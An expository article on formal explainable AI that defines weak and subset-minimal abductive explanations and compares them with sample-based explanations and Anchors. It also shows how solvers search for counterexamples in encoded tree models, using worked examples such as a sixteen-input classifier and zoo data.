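# Weak and strong abductive explanations: checking sufficient reasons by searching for counterexamples

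## What an abductive explanation claims

An abductive explanation of one prediction by a machine-learning classifier is a claim that the values of some of the input's features guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. The idea belongs to formal explainable AI, a field that took shape around 2018 and uses logic and automated reasoning to explain what trained models do. Better-known tools such as LIME and Anchors try the classifier on a sample of inputs and estimate from the results which features matter. An abductive explanation has to hold without exception, so one input that has the specified feature values but gets a different class refutes it. A computer can therefore check the explanation by searching for such an input.

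*Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) gives the example of a bank client whose loan application was refused because he is unemployed. Read as an abductive explanation, this means that unemployment alone is enough for a refusal, so the bank's classifier refuses every unemployed applicant, including those with large savings or a wealthy guarantor. If the classifier accepts even one unemployed applicant with large savings, the explanation is false, although the first client still has no job and no loan. Unemployment was then at most part of what decided his case, and a correct explanation has to mention something else as well, perhaps his low savings.

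### The definition

A *classifier* is a function, usually written κ (kappa), that assigns a class such as "accept" or "refuse" to every input. An input is a list of values, one for each feature. The *feature space* is the set of all combinations of feature values, including combinations that no real applicant has had. The *instance* is the input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) under discussion, and its *prediction* is the class κ(v). *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) also requires that κ is not constant. The features could not explain the predictions of a classifier that refused everybody.

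Now let X be a set of features. X is a *weak abductive explanation*, or weak AXp, of the prediction κ(v) if the following holds:

> for all x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The condition is that the classifier puts every possible input with the same values as the instance on the features in X in the same class as the instance, whatever values the other features take. A *counterexample* is an input that matches the instance on X but is put in a different class.

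The formula does not constrain inputs that differ from the instance on some feature in X. The bank's classifier may also refuse many employed applicants without contradicting the unemployment explanation, which means that unemployment is sufficient for a refusal, whether or not it is necessary. Marques-Silva describes these explanations as "localized". The values come from a particular instance, but the guarantee holds across the whole feature space.

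The set of all features is always a weak AXp, as *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out, because the only input that matches the instance on every feature is the instance itself. Adding a feature to a weak AXp always gives another weak AXp, since it can only shrink the set of inputs that the guarantee has to cover. A weak AXp can therefore contain any number of unnecessary features. An *abductive explanation* (AXp) is a weak AXp that contains none. It is *subset-minimal*, meaning that the guarantee fails if any feature is removed.

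Explanations often include redundant features, even when the model is considered easy to interpret. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions. A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, and people are usually advised to read the sequence of results as the explanation. For the instance in the example, the tree tests all five features, but features 3 and 5 are enough, because when they are fixed, all eight combinations of the other three lead to the same class. The sequence is therefore a weak AXp with three redundant features, and in larger trees the redundancy can grow without limit.

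Subset-minimal does not mean smallest. A *smallest* AXp is one for which no sufficient set has fewer features, and an instance can have AXps of different sizes. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a university admissions classifier that looks at work experience, whether the application is a first one, the entrance exam and grades. For an applicant with a "yes" on all four, they find three explanations:

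- work experience and grades;
- work experience, a first application and the exam;
- a first application, the exam and grades.

No feature can be removed from any of the three sets, so each is an AXp, but only the pair is smallest. Predictions on real data can have more AXps. The same paper describes a classifier that predicts a US House member's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, the prediction has 30 AXps, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. Fixing the nine votes in either one leaves seven free, so the prediction is guaranteed for 128 different voting records.

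A *contrastive explanation* (CXp) identifies which features would have to change for the prediction to change. A set of features is a weak CXp if some input matches the instance on all the other features but gets a different class, and it is a CXp if it is also subset-minimal. A CXp requires only one such input to exist, whereas an AXp must hold for every input that matches the instance on the AXp's features. The set of all AXps for an instance determines the set of all its CXps, and vice versa.

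### A classifier with sixteen inputs

With few enough features, anyone can check these definitions by reading a table. For example, a classifier with four features, each with value 0 or 1, has a feature space of sixteen points. The instance is 1111, which has class 1. Each of the three columns on the right marks the inputs that match the instance on one set of features.

| Input (x₁x₂x₃x₄) | Class κ(x) | Matches on {1,2} | Matches on {2,4} | Matches on {1,2,3} |
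|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | | | |
| 0001 | 0 | | | |
| 0010 | 0 | | | |
| 0011 | 0 | | | |
| 0100 | 0 | | | |
| 0101 | 1 | | yes | |
| 0110 | 0 | | | |
| 0111 | 1 | | yes | |
| 1000 | 1 | | | |
| 1001 | 0 | | | |
| 1010 | 0 | | | |
| 1011 | 0 | | | |
| 1100 | 1 | yes | | |
| 1101 | 1 | yes | yes | |
| 1110 | 1 | yes | | yes |
| 1111 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The set {1,2} is a weak AXp because all four inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, namely 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, have class 1. To check whether it is also an AXp, we drop one feature at a time. With only feature 1 fixed, 1001 is a counterexample, since it has x₁ = 1 and class 0. With only feature 2 fixed, 0100 is a counterexample, since it has x₂ = 1 and class 0. Both features are needed, so {1,2} is an AXp.

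The set {2,4} is also an AXp. The inputs that match on it are 0101, 0111, 1101 and 1111, all of class 1. Dropping feature 4 admits the counterexample 0100 again, and dropping feature 2 admits 0001. There are no other AXps. Six of the sixteen possible sets of features are weak AXps, namely these two and the four larger sets that contain at least one of them.

One of those larger sets is {1,2,3}. Only 1110 and 1111 match on it, and both have class 1, so the guarantee holds. But feature 3 is unnecessary because {1,2} already suffices. Therefore {1,2,3} is a weak AXp but not an AXp.

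The classifier uses feature 3, although neither AXp contains it. The inputs 1000 and 1010 differ only in feature 3 and have different classes. An AXp describes what is enough for the class of one instance, so it can leave out features that the classifier uses elsewhere. Feature 2 belongs to both AXps, and changing it alone gives 1011, which has class 0, so {2} is a CXp. The other CXp is {1,4}, because changing either feature alone leaves the class as it was, while changing both gives 0110, which has class 0.

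Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, reserve the word "because" for decisions that have exactly one subset-minimal explanation. Their example is a classifier that admits a student who has passed the entrance exam and has at least one of good grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg has passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has poor grades. The exam is enough to admit him when combined with either the earlier application or the work experience. Neither pair is more *the* reason than the other, so Darwiche and Hirth decline to say that the classifier admits Greg because of either. By this standard, "refused because unemployed" implies more than an AXp does, since it also rules out any second, independent ground for the refusal. An AXp on its own supports only the looser, everyday sense of "because".

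### Where the idea comes from

Two research groups independently arrived at the definition. Shih and colleagues published theirs in May 2018 under the name *prime-implicant explanation*, or PI-explanation. An implicant of a Boolean formula is a set of variable values that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. A prime implicant is an implicant that no longer guarantees this if any value is removed. A PI-explanation is a prime implicant that the instance satisfies. The group translated each yes-or-no classifier into a decision diagram, from which an algorithm could extract the explanations.

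Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* in November 2018, with a conference version in early 2019. Their method skips the translation into a diagram. It needs only a description of the classifier as a set of constraints and a solver that can tell whether one statement follows from others. They tried it on neural networks. For yes-or-no classifiers, the two definitions are equivalent.

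The word "abductive" comes from this second paper. It can be misleading because abduction in philosophy usually means inferring the most plausible cause of something observed, and that inference may be wrong. Logic-based abduction requires logical entailment and does not consider plausibility. It starts from a background theory, a set of candidate hypotheses and an observation (the technical term is "manifestation"). A solution is a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. For a classifier, the theory is the description of κ, the hypotheses are the statements "feature i has value vᵢ", and the observation is the prediction. In the sixteen-row example, the hypotheses x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, together with the table, entail class 1.

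*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a recent controversy over whether AXps are a case of logic-based abduction. Marques-Silva thinks they are and spells out the translation, which seems correct. Any selection of the instance's values is consistent with the classifier, because the instance has all of them, and requiring those values to entail the prediction is equivalent to the weak AXp formula. The only extra condition is that solutions must be subset-minimal.

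### Weak, strong and sufficient

Researchers agree far more on the concepts than on the terminology. "Weak AXp" and "AXp" are the standard terms in Marques-Silva's work. Other groups have adopted them, for example in Cooper and Amgoud's *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) and in *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for querying classifiers.

The term "sufficient reason" is less settled. Darwiche and Hirth introduced it as a new name for the PI-explanation, which is minimal by definition. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) don't require minimality, so every instance is a sufficient reason for itself, and they treat finding a smallest one as a separate problem. On the *Sufficient Reasons* page of the documentation for PyXAI, a software library for computing explanations, an "abductive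 explanation" is any set that guarantees the prediction, and only a subset-minimal one is a "sufficient reason", as in Darwiche and Hirth. Marques-Silva's survey uses "abductive explanation" in a narrower sense than PyXAI does.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses "AXp, or strong AXp" for a weak AXp that is subset-minimal, so "strong AXp" there means the same as "AXp". The other definitions compared below don't use the word "strong", and outside that paper it is best treated as informal.

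| Source | Any set that guarantees the prediction | The same, with subset-minimality |
|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | no separate name | PI-explanation |
| Darwiche and Hirth | no separate name | sufficient reason |
| Barceló and colleagues | sufficient reason | no separate name |
| Marques-Silva | weak AXp | AXp |
| PyXAI | abductive explanation | sufficient reason |
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026 | weak AXp | AXp or strong AXp |

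Logicians also use these adjectives in the opposite way, calling a condition weaker when it is easier to satisfy. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) looks for "weaker" sufficient reasons and values them because they convey more about the decision. In this sense {1,2} is weaker than {1,2,3}, since four inputs satisfy {1,2} and only two satisfy {1,2,3}, even though {1,2} is the "strong" AXp of the pair.

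The more serious risk is that readers take "weak" to describe the guarantee, as if a weak AXp held only for most inputs or only for nearby ones. The word concerns only whether the set contains features it could do without, not how many inputs the guarantee covers. The weak AXp {1,2,3} has one feature too many, but no input in the feature space contradicts it. An explanation can also have no redundant features and still have a narrow guarantee, as happens when a tool tests it only against a sample. If the sample consists of 1111, 1000 and 0011, feature 1 alone accounts for every class in it, and no smaller set does. However, the input 1001, which is not in the sample, refutes that explanation.

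## Sufficient on one instance, on a sample, or on every possible input

The definition of a weak AXp begins "for all x in the feature space". Replacing the feature space with some smaller set of inputs S gives a weaker claim:

> for all x in S: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

If this holds, X is *sufficient on S*. How much that means depends on which inputs S contains.

If S contains only the instance v, the only input to check is v itself, which has the class κ(v) whatever X is. Every set of features passes, even the empty set, so passing gives an explanation no support. The bank's refused client is unemployed. If he is also left-handed, "refused because left-handed" fits his case as well as "refused because unemployed".

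Let S be a *sample*, a finite collection of inputs whose classes are known, such as the training data or the results of querying the model. A set of features that is sufficient on a sample is a *sample-based weak AXp*. It is a *sample-based AXp* if removing any feature would make it insufficient on that sample. These definitions come from *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* calls sample-based explanations "model-agnostic" and those that cover the whole feature space "model-aware". When S is the whole feature space, the condition is the original one, and a set X that meets it is a weak AXp.

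A weak AXp X is sufficient on every sample, because any input in the sample that matches the instance on X is also in the feature space and so has the class κ(v). By the same reasoning, a set of features that is sufficient on a sample is sufficient on any subset of that sample, so adding inputs to a sample can remove sufficient sets but never add any. A set that is sufficient on a sample may not be a weak AXp, because an input outside the sample may match the instance on those features and have a different class.

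An AXp remains sufficient on every sample, but it may not be minimal there, because a part of it may be enough. Amgoud and colleagues prove that every AXp contains at least one sample-based AXp of the same instance.

### Seven points out of sixteen

Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, illustrate the difference with the classifier tabulated earlier, which has sixteen possible inputs. Their sample contains seven of them, and the instance is again 1111, with class 1.

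| Input in the sample | Class | Matches 1111 on {1} | Matches 1111 on {2,4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | | |
| 0010 | 0 | | |
| 0011 | 0 | | |
| 0110 | 0 | | |
| 1000 | 1 | yes | |
| 1100 | 1 | yes | |
| 1111 | 1 | yes | yes |

Both {1} and {2,4} pass, since every matching input has class 1. Both are also minimal. The empty set fails because the sample contains both classes, feature 2 alone fails on 0110, and feature 4 alone fails on 0011. The sample has no other AXps for this instance.

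In the full table, the inputs 1001, 1010 and 1011 all have x₁ = 1 and class 0, so each is a counterexample to {1}. The set {2,4} has no counterexamples, since it is one of the instance's two AXps.

The sample gives no sign of this outcome, and if anything it supports the wrong explanation better. Three sampled inputs, including the instance, match on {1} and all have the same class, whereas {2,4} passes only because no other sampled input matches the instance on those features. Nine inputs lie outside the sample, so 2⁹ = 512 different two-class classifiers agree with all seven rows. The set {1} is sufficient over the whole space for 16 of them, and {2,4} for 64. One of the 16 is a decision tree that Marques-Silva and colleagues trained on the seven points. It tests only feature 1, so {1} is a correct AXp for the tree but not for the classifier in the table.

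Sample-based AXps have been called "optimistic". Such an explanation holds over the whole space only if no unseen input contradicts it. When the sample grows, an existing explanation may need more features, but it cannot lose any, because the counterexample that made each feature necessary is still in the sample. In this example, {1} also needs feature 2, which gives the AXp {1,2}.

Contrastive explanations behave in the opposite way, and the paper calls the sample-based ones "pessimistic". The sample's CXps are {1,2} and {1,4}. Each has a supporting input in the sample, so more data can't refute the claim that changing those features can change the class. More data can only show that fewer changes are enough. The input 1011 does this for {1,2} by making {2} a CXp, and it also refutes {1} as an abductive explanation.

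### Finding a sample-based explanation

Only inputs with a different class from the instance can contradict an explanation. For each such input in the sample, the algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues lists the features whose values differ from the instance's. A set X of features is sufficient on the sample exactly when it contains at least one feature from every list, because a counterexample must match the instance on every feature in X.

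The algorithm starts with all the features in X and tries to drop them one at a time. For each list, it keeps count of how many of the listed features are still in X. Dropping a feature lowers the count of every list that contains it. If a count reaches zero, the corresponding input is now a counterexample, so the algorithm puts the feature back and restores the counts. The following are the counts for the seven-point sample when the algorithm tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

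| Class-0 input | Differs from 1111 on | Start | Drop 1 | Drop 2 | Drop 3 | Drop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0010 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0011 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1, 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Result | | | dropped | kept | dropped | kept |

The algorithm returns {2,4}. With the order 2, 3, 4, 1 it returns {1} instead, so the arbitrary choice of order determines whether the user gets the explanation that holds everywhere.

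With m features and n points, the algorithm takes O(mn) steps, because it goes through the lists at most twice for each feature. An earlier algorithm in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* rechecks the whole sample after each removal, which takes O(m²n). Compiling the lists already takes O(mn), so Marques-Silva and colleagues regard their algorithm as optimal. Its running time does not depend on what kind of model produced the classes.

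Finding a *smallest* sample-based AXp is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The task amounts to the set-cover problem, finding the fewest sets that together cover a given collection. The number of sample-based AXps can also grow exponentially. If the lists are {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and so on, an explanation can take either feature from each pair, so there are 2^(m/2) explanations.

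In practice, datasets of ordinary size are manageable. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested 30 datasets with between 1,000 and over a million rows and between 10 and 250 features. Finding one sample-based AXp took at most 71.3 seconds, and finding a smallest one took at most 66.8 seconds. Those times exclude a preparatory step that keeps only the minimal lists, which are the sample-based CXps. This step took more than 250 seconds on seven of the 30 datasets and nearly nine hours on the slowest. The algorithm for finding a single AXp can also run on the unreduced lists.

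### What Anchors estimates

Anyone who can query a model can also try inputs that are not in the data. Anchors works in this way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule that the instance satisfies and that almost always preserves its prediction. One of their rules for predicting that a person earns more than $50,000 a year is "country is US, married, work hours > 45". "Almost always" is relative to a *perturbation distribution* D, which generates variations of the instance. The *precision* of a rule A is the probability that the model gives the same class to a random variation that satisfies the rule:

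> prec(A) = P(κ(z) = κ(v)), where z is drawn from D restricted to inputs that satisfy A.

An anchor must have a precision of at least τ, which is 0.95 in the paper. Computing the precision exactly is infeasible for an arbitrary model, so Anchors estimates it. The search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision, which it narrows by drawing more inputs and querying the model. To save queries, it samples mainly from the rules that are hardest to rank. It keeps the ten best candidates after each round. Among the rules whose lower bound exceeds τ, it returns the one with the greatest *coverage*, the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies the rule.

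The resulting guarantee is P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05. The paper sets both τ and 1 − δ to 95%, but they measure different things. The threshold τ limits how many of the matching inputs may be exceptions. The confidence 1 − δ accounts for sampling error, since an unlucky set of samples can make a poor rule look good. Neither number is the probability that the rule has no counterexamples. A rule with a precision of 0.96 is a valid anchor even though 4% of the matching inputs, weighted by D, contradict it.

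The choice of D matters as much as the threshold. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features in the rule and copy all the other features together from one row of a validation dataset. Suppose the seven points above are that dataset. Testing {1} means setting x₁ to 1 in each row, which gives 1000 twice and 1010, 1011, 1110, 1100 and 1111 once each. Two of the seven have class 0, so the precision of {1} is 5/7, or about 0.71, well below the threshold. The sample alone could not reveal this error, because finding it required querying new inputs. The precision of {2,4} is 1.

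Sampling from D never produces the remaining counterexample, 1001, because no row in the dataset has the values 0, 0, 1 for features 2 to 4. If 1001 had been the only counterexample, {1} would have had a precision of exactly 1 under D, and drawing more samples would not have revealed it.

A counterexample that D can generate may still be too rare to appear in the sample. If one matching input in a thousand is a counterexample, 500 independent draws will miss all of them about 61% of the time. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) gives 500 as a typical number of draws for its adapted versions of Anchors and LIME, and warns that such methods may miss counterexamples. Formal checks of real anchors have found counterexamples.

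*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a more general limitation. If the model could be a decision tree of any size, knowing only that an anchor has precision p, where p is less than 1, does not determine the class of any input in a finite random sample. Whatever classes the sampled inputs are given, some tree assigns exactly those classes and still gives the anchor precision p. The proof puts a box around each sampled input whose assigned class contradicts the anchor, and makes the boxes small enough that together they fit within the share of exceptions that p permits.

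Anchors can still serve their intended purpose of helping people predict what a model will usually do. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied them to held-out test data for three datasets and three types of model, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Accepting a few exceptions also makes it possible to prove that an explanation can be found efficiently. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) presents an algorithm that uses only queries to the model to find a small set of features that is sufficient with high probability. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required, though it also depends on how many features it takes to determine the model's predictions.

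### Explanations that contradict each other

When a tool explains more than one decision, exceptions can also let two explanations with different predictions apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for anchors, but think it unlikely because anchors have high precision, and suggest alerting the user if it happens. Sample-based AXps can conflict in this way even when none of them has an exception in the sample.

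Amgoud and colleagues give a loan example. One applicant's explanation is "accepted because aged 45 or under", and another's is "rejected because the salary is 50K or less". A customer aged 30 with a salary of 40K matches both. The classifier can give this customer only one answer, so we know without querying it that at least one explanation is false. Explanations that hold over the whole feature space never conflict in this way, because an input that matched both would have to be in two classes.

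Their 2023 paper defines two requirements for an *explainer*, a procedure that assigns explanations to the instances in a sample. *Success* means every instance gets at least one explanation. *Coherence* means no possible input matches explanations for two different classes. The paper proves that no explainer choosing among subset-minimal sample-based explanations can meet both requirements for every classifier and every sample.

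Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, give a proof with two features and three points:

| Input (x₁x₂) | Class | Subset-minimal explanation on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | x₂ = 1 |
| 10 | 1 | x₁ = 1 |
| 00 | 2 | x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 |

The only minimal explanation for 01 is x₂ = 1, because no other point in the sample has that value, while 00 shares x₁ = 0 and has another class. By the same reasoning, the only minimal explanation for 10 is x₁ = 1. To satisfy success, the explainer must therefore return x₂ = 1 for class 0 and x₁ = 1 for class 1. The unseen input 11 matches both, so the explainer violates coherence.

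Some samples do allow both requirements to be met. In the seven-point sample, an explainer can give x₁ = 1 as the explanation for every point of class 1 and x₁ = 0 for every point of class 0. These explanations are minimal, they cover every point, and no input matches both. But both are false of the full table, where 1001 refutes the first and 0101 the second. The 2023 paper describes coherence as the correctness of explanations, which overstates it, because coherence proves only that the explanations agree with one another. Incoherence does prove that something is wrong.

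Conflicts are very common. Amgoud and colleagues built the complete feature space for five small or shortened datasets, took a random part of it as the sample, and counted the explanations that conflicted with no other. When the sample contained a quarter of all possible inputs, at most 0.02% of the explanations were free of conflict. With half of the inputs, the share was between 0.04% and 3.5%, depending on the dataset, and with fifteen sixteenths it was only 39% to 67%. These are not strictly shares of correct explanations, as the paper treats them, because one of two conflicting explanations may be true and an explanation without conflicts may be false. Real samples usually cover far less than a quarter of the feature space, so conflicts are to be expected.

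Discarding every explanation involved in a conflict restores coherence, but in a second experiment on the same datasets it left every instance unexplained. A milder approach is to form groups of mutually compatible explanations, select the best groups, and keep only the explanations that appear in every selected group. Selecting the groups with the most explanations left 40% to 60% of the instances explained, while selecting those that cover the most instances left 14% to 96% explained.

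Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui keep success and coherence but give up minimality. In the three-point example, the explainer can still explain the input 10 by x₁ = 1, but explain 01 by "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1". The condition x₁ = 0 is redundant on the sample, but it prevents the explanation from applying to 11. The argument for giving up minimality is that people may have a legal right to an explanation, and a redundant condition does less harm than a contradiction.

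The simplest way to do this is to return the entire instance as its own explanation, which is always coherent but uninformative. The paper's *irrefutable* explainer does better by returning every sample-based weak AXp that conflicts with no sample-based weak AXp for another class. Its explanations can still be long. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, the sample-based AXp "gives milk" is enough to classify an antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" a crow as a bird. The two conflict because a feathered animal that gives milk would satisfy both. One irrefutable explanation for the antelope has 14 features, including that it has four legs and a tail and is not venomous, and removing any of them makes it refutable.

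A *surrogate* explainer gives shorter explanations. It trains a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, that agrees with the original on every point in the sample, and then computes explanations of this surrogate over the whole feature space. These explanations are coherent because they all describe one classifier. For the zoo data, the antelope's explanation is "gives milk" and the crow's is "gives no milk and has feathers". However, the guarantee applies only to the surrogate, so an explanation can be wrong about the original classifier if the two disagree outside the sample, as {1} was in the seven-point example.

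### The case for samples

Checking the whole feature space instead is not always possible. A solver needs a complete logical description of the model, which the owner may refuse to disclose or which may reveal sensitive data. Some models are also hard to describe in logic. Marques-Silva and colleagues mention support vector machines with kernels, which separate classes using a similarity function. Other models are so large that the check is too slow. A sample-based check needs only a table of inputs and classes.

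Checking sufficiency on a sample is also fast enough to use inside other tools. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* describes nuSHAP, which scores each feature by how much it contributes to making sets of features sufficient. Calculating the scores requires many sufficiency checks. For complex models, nuSHAP runs these checks on a sample because checking the whole space would take too long.

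Samples may still be preferable when the whole space can be checked, because the whole space includes inputs that will never occur. The zoo explanations for the antelope and the crow conflict only over a feathered animal that gives milk, and the dataset contains no such animal. A user who cares only about real animals may reasonably prefer the short explanations to the one with 14 features. Amgoud and colleagues caution that their figures on conflicts may not entirely reflect problems in which real inputs occupy only a small part of the feature space.

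But an input can be possible even if it is absent from the data. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* gives the example of a classifier that labels a mouse a mammal because mice feed their young milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because eagles lay eggs. A sample without a platypus would support both explanations, even though a platypus feeds its young milk and lays eggs. Similarly, a bank can establish from its records that it has refused every unemployed applicant so far, but it has to search inputs outside those records to establish that its classifier would refuse every possible one.

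## How a search for a counterexample works

To check whether a set of features X is a weak AXp, we negate the definition, which gives the *counterexample query*:

> Is there an x in the feature space such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)?

If no such x exists, X is a weak AXp. If one exists, it is a counterexample, and the features outside X form a weak CXp.

Real models have far too many possible inputs to list in a table, so the work goes to a *solver*, a general-purpose program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that there are none. The check has six steps:

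1. Encode the model, by writing the calculation that turns an input into a class as a set of constraints.
2. Fix the claimed features, by adding xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X.
3. Leave the other features free to take any value in their domains.
4. Demand another class, by adding κ(x) ≠ κ(v).
5. Run the solver on all the constraints together.
6. If the solver returns an input, run the real model on it and confirm that the class is different.

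The encoding from step 1 can be reused for every explanation of the same model, and each check needs only one call to the solver.

Three kinds of solver are common. A *SAT solver* handles formulas whose variables are all true or false. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey reports that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. An *SMT solver* ("satisfiability modulo theories") also handles arithmetic. Given x₁ + x₂ > 10 and x₁ < 0, it can deduce that x₂ > 10 and return a solution such as x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 12. A *mixed-integer linear programming solver* handles linear inequalities over whole and real numbers, and can find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression.

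The choice of solver depends on how the model reaches its decision. In a random forest, many decision trees vote and the majority wins. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, express the trees and the vote in true-or-false variables, so a SAT solver is enough. Boosted trees add up real numbers instead of counting votes, and earlier encodings needed SMT or mixed-integer solvers.

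### Encoding boosted trees

A boosted-tree model, such as the XGBoost library produces, has one or more decision trees for each class. An input follows one path through each tree and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. The score of a class is the sum of the numbers from its trees, and the class with the highest score wins. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, turn this calculation into constraints for an SMT solver:

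- Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf becomes an implication. If the input passes every test on the path, the tree's output is the number at the leaf.
- Each class gets an equation that sets its score to the sum of its trees' outputs.
- To demand another class, the query requires at least one other class to score as high as the predicted class or higher.

Their example is a very small model of the zoo data, with one tree per class and one test per tree. The last two columns below give the scores of two animals from the dataset, with the winning score in bold.

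| Class | Test | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
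| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

The amphibian tree has two paths, so it becomes two implications, "tail → r₁ = −0.0547" and "no tail → r₁ = 0.0079", where r₁ is the tree's output. The amphibian score is r₁ because the class has only one tree. The models in the paper's experiments have 50 trees per class, each three tests deep, so each class's score is the sum of 50 outputs.

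### The pit viper and the toad

The model classes the pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this prediction with the rule "no hair, no milk, not toothed and no fins". A toad also has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but the model classes it as an amphibian, so the rule is not sufficient.

As the table shows, the rule is far from sufficient for "reptile". The model doesn't test for hair or teeth, so half of the rule has no effect on any prediction. The other half rules out "mammal" and "fish" but leaves five tested features free: tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom. These have 32 combinations, and only three give "reptile". A solver could return any of the other 29 as a counterexample, including some that match no real animal, such as one with feathers and six legs.

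Ignatiev and colleagues then used the solver to repair the rule, and obtained a longer explanation that it proved sufficient:

> no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail

The six values fix the score of every class except "reptile", and the highest of these fixed scores is −0.0537, for "mammal". The "reptile" score then depends only on venom and is never below −0.0445, so "reptile" has the highest score for every possible input with these six values.

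None of the six features is redundant. If the explanation left out the tail, for example, an animal with no tail and no venom would score higher as an amphibian (0.0079) than as a reptile (−0.0445). Venom could replace the tail, because it raises the reptile score to 0.0290, which is higher than the amphibian score with or without a tail. The pit viper therefore has two AXps. The one that the solver returned can leave out venom, the only feature that the reptile tree tests, because its six features already rule out the other classes.

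### Features with infinitely many values

Age, income and distance can take infinitely many values, but a tree only compares them with a few thresholds. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, give a tree with four paths as an example:

- age ≥ 30 and income ≥ 50k → output −1
- age ≥ 30 and income < 50k → output 1
- age ≥ 25 and age < 30 → output 3
- age < 25 → output −2

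Ages 31 and 75 always lead to the same output here because both are above every threshold. Any set of trees divides the feature space into finitely many regions and gives the same output throughout each one. A solver can therefore prove a claim about infinitely many inputs by ruling out regions.

Some encodings use a separate true-or-false variable for each comparison, so they need constraints to connect the comparisons, such as "age < 25 implies age < 30". Without these constraints, a solver could return a person who is under 25 but not under 30. PyXAI's developers call them a *domain theory* and consider them crucial for correct explanations. A feature with several categories, such as occupation, similarly needs a constraint that exactly one category applies.

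In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) works through an example with two trees. The model predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground at a site slide sideways towards an open slope such as a riverbank.

| Tree | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | groundwater shallower than 2.5 m, shaking below 0.42 g | 0.3 |
| 1 | groundwater shallower than 2.5 m, shaking 0.42 g or more | 0.5 |
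| 1 | groundwater at 2.5 m or deeper, shaking below 0.42 g | −0.1 |
| 1 | groundwater at 2.5 m or deeper, shaking 0.42 g or more | 0.05 |
| 2 | less than 1 km from the slope | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 km or more from the slope | −0.3 |

The model predicts sliding if the two outputs add up to more than 0. A site 0.5 km from the slope, with groundwater at 5.5 m and shaking of 0.45 g, has a score of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the model predicts sliding.

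Suppose the explanation is the groundwater depth alone. With the depth fixed at 5.5 m, tree 1 can give −0.1 or 0.05, and tree 2 can still give −0.3. A site with the same depth and shaking, but 2 km from the slope, scores −0.25 and is a counterexample. Suppose instead that the explanation is the distance alone. Tree 2 must then give 0.2 and tree 1 gives at least −0.1, so the distance is sufficient because the score is at least 0.1 whatever the depth and shaking.

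Adding up the lowest output of each tree doesn't always show whether a counterexample exists. Two trees may test the same feature in such a way that no input can reach the lowest leaf of both. The solver then has to work out which leaves a single input can reach together. Kumar's full model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total.

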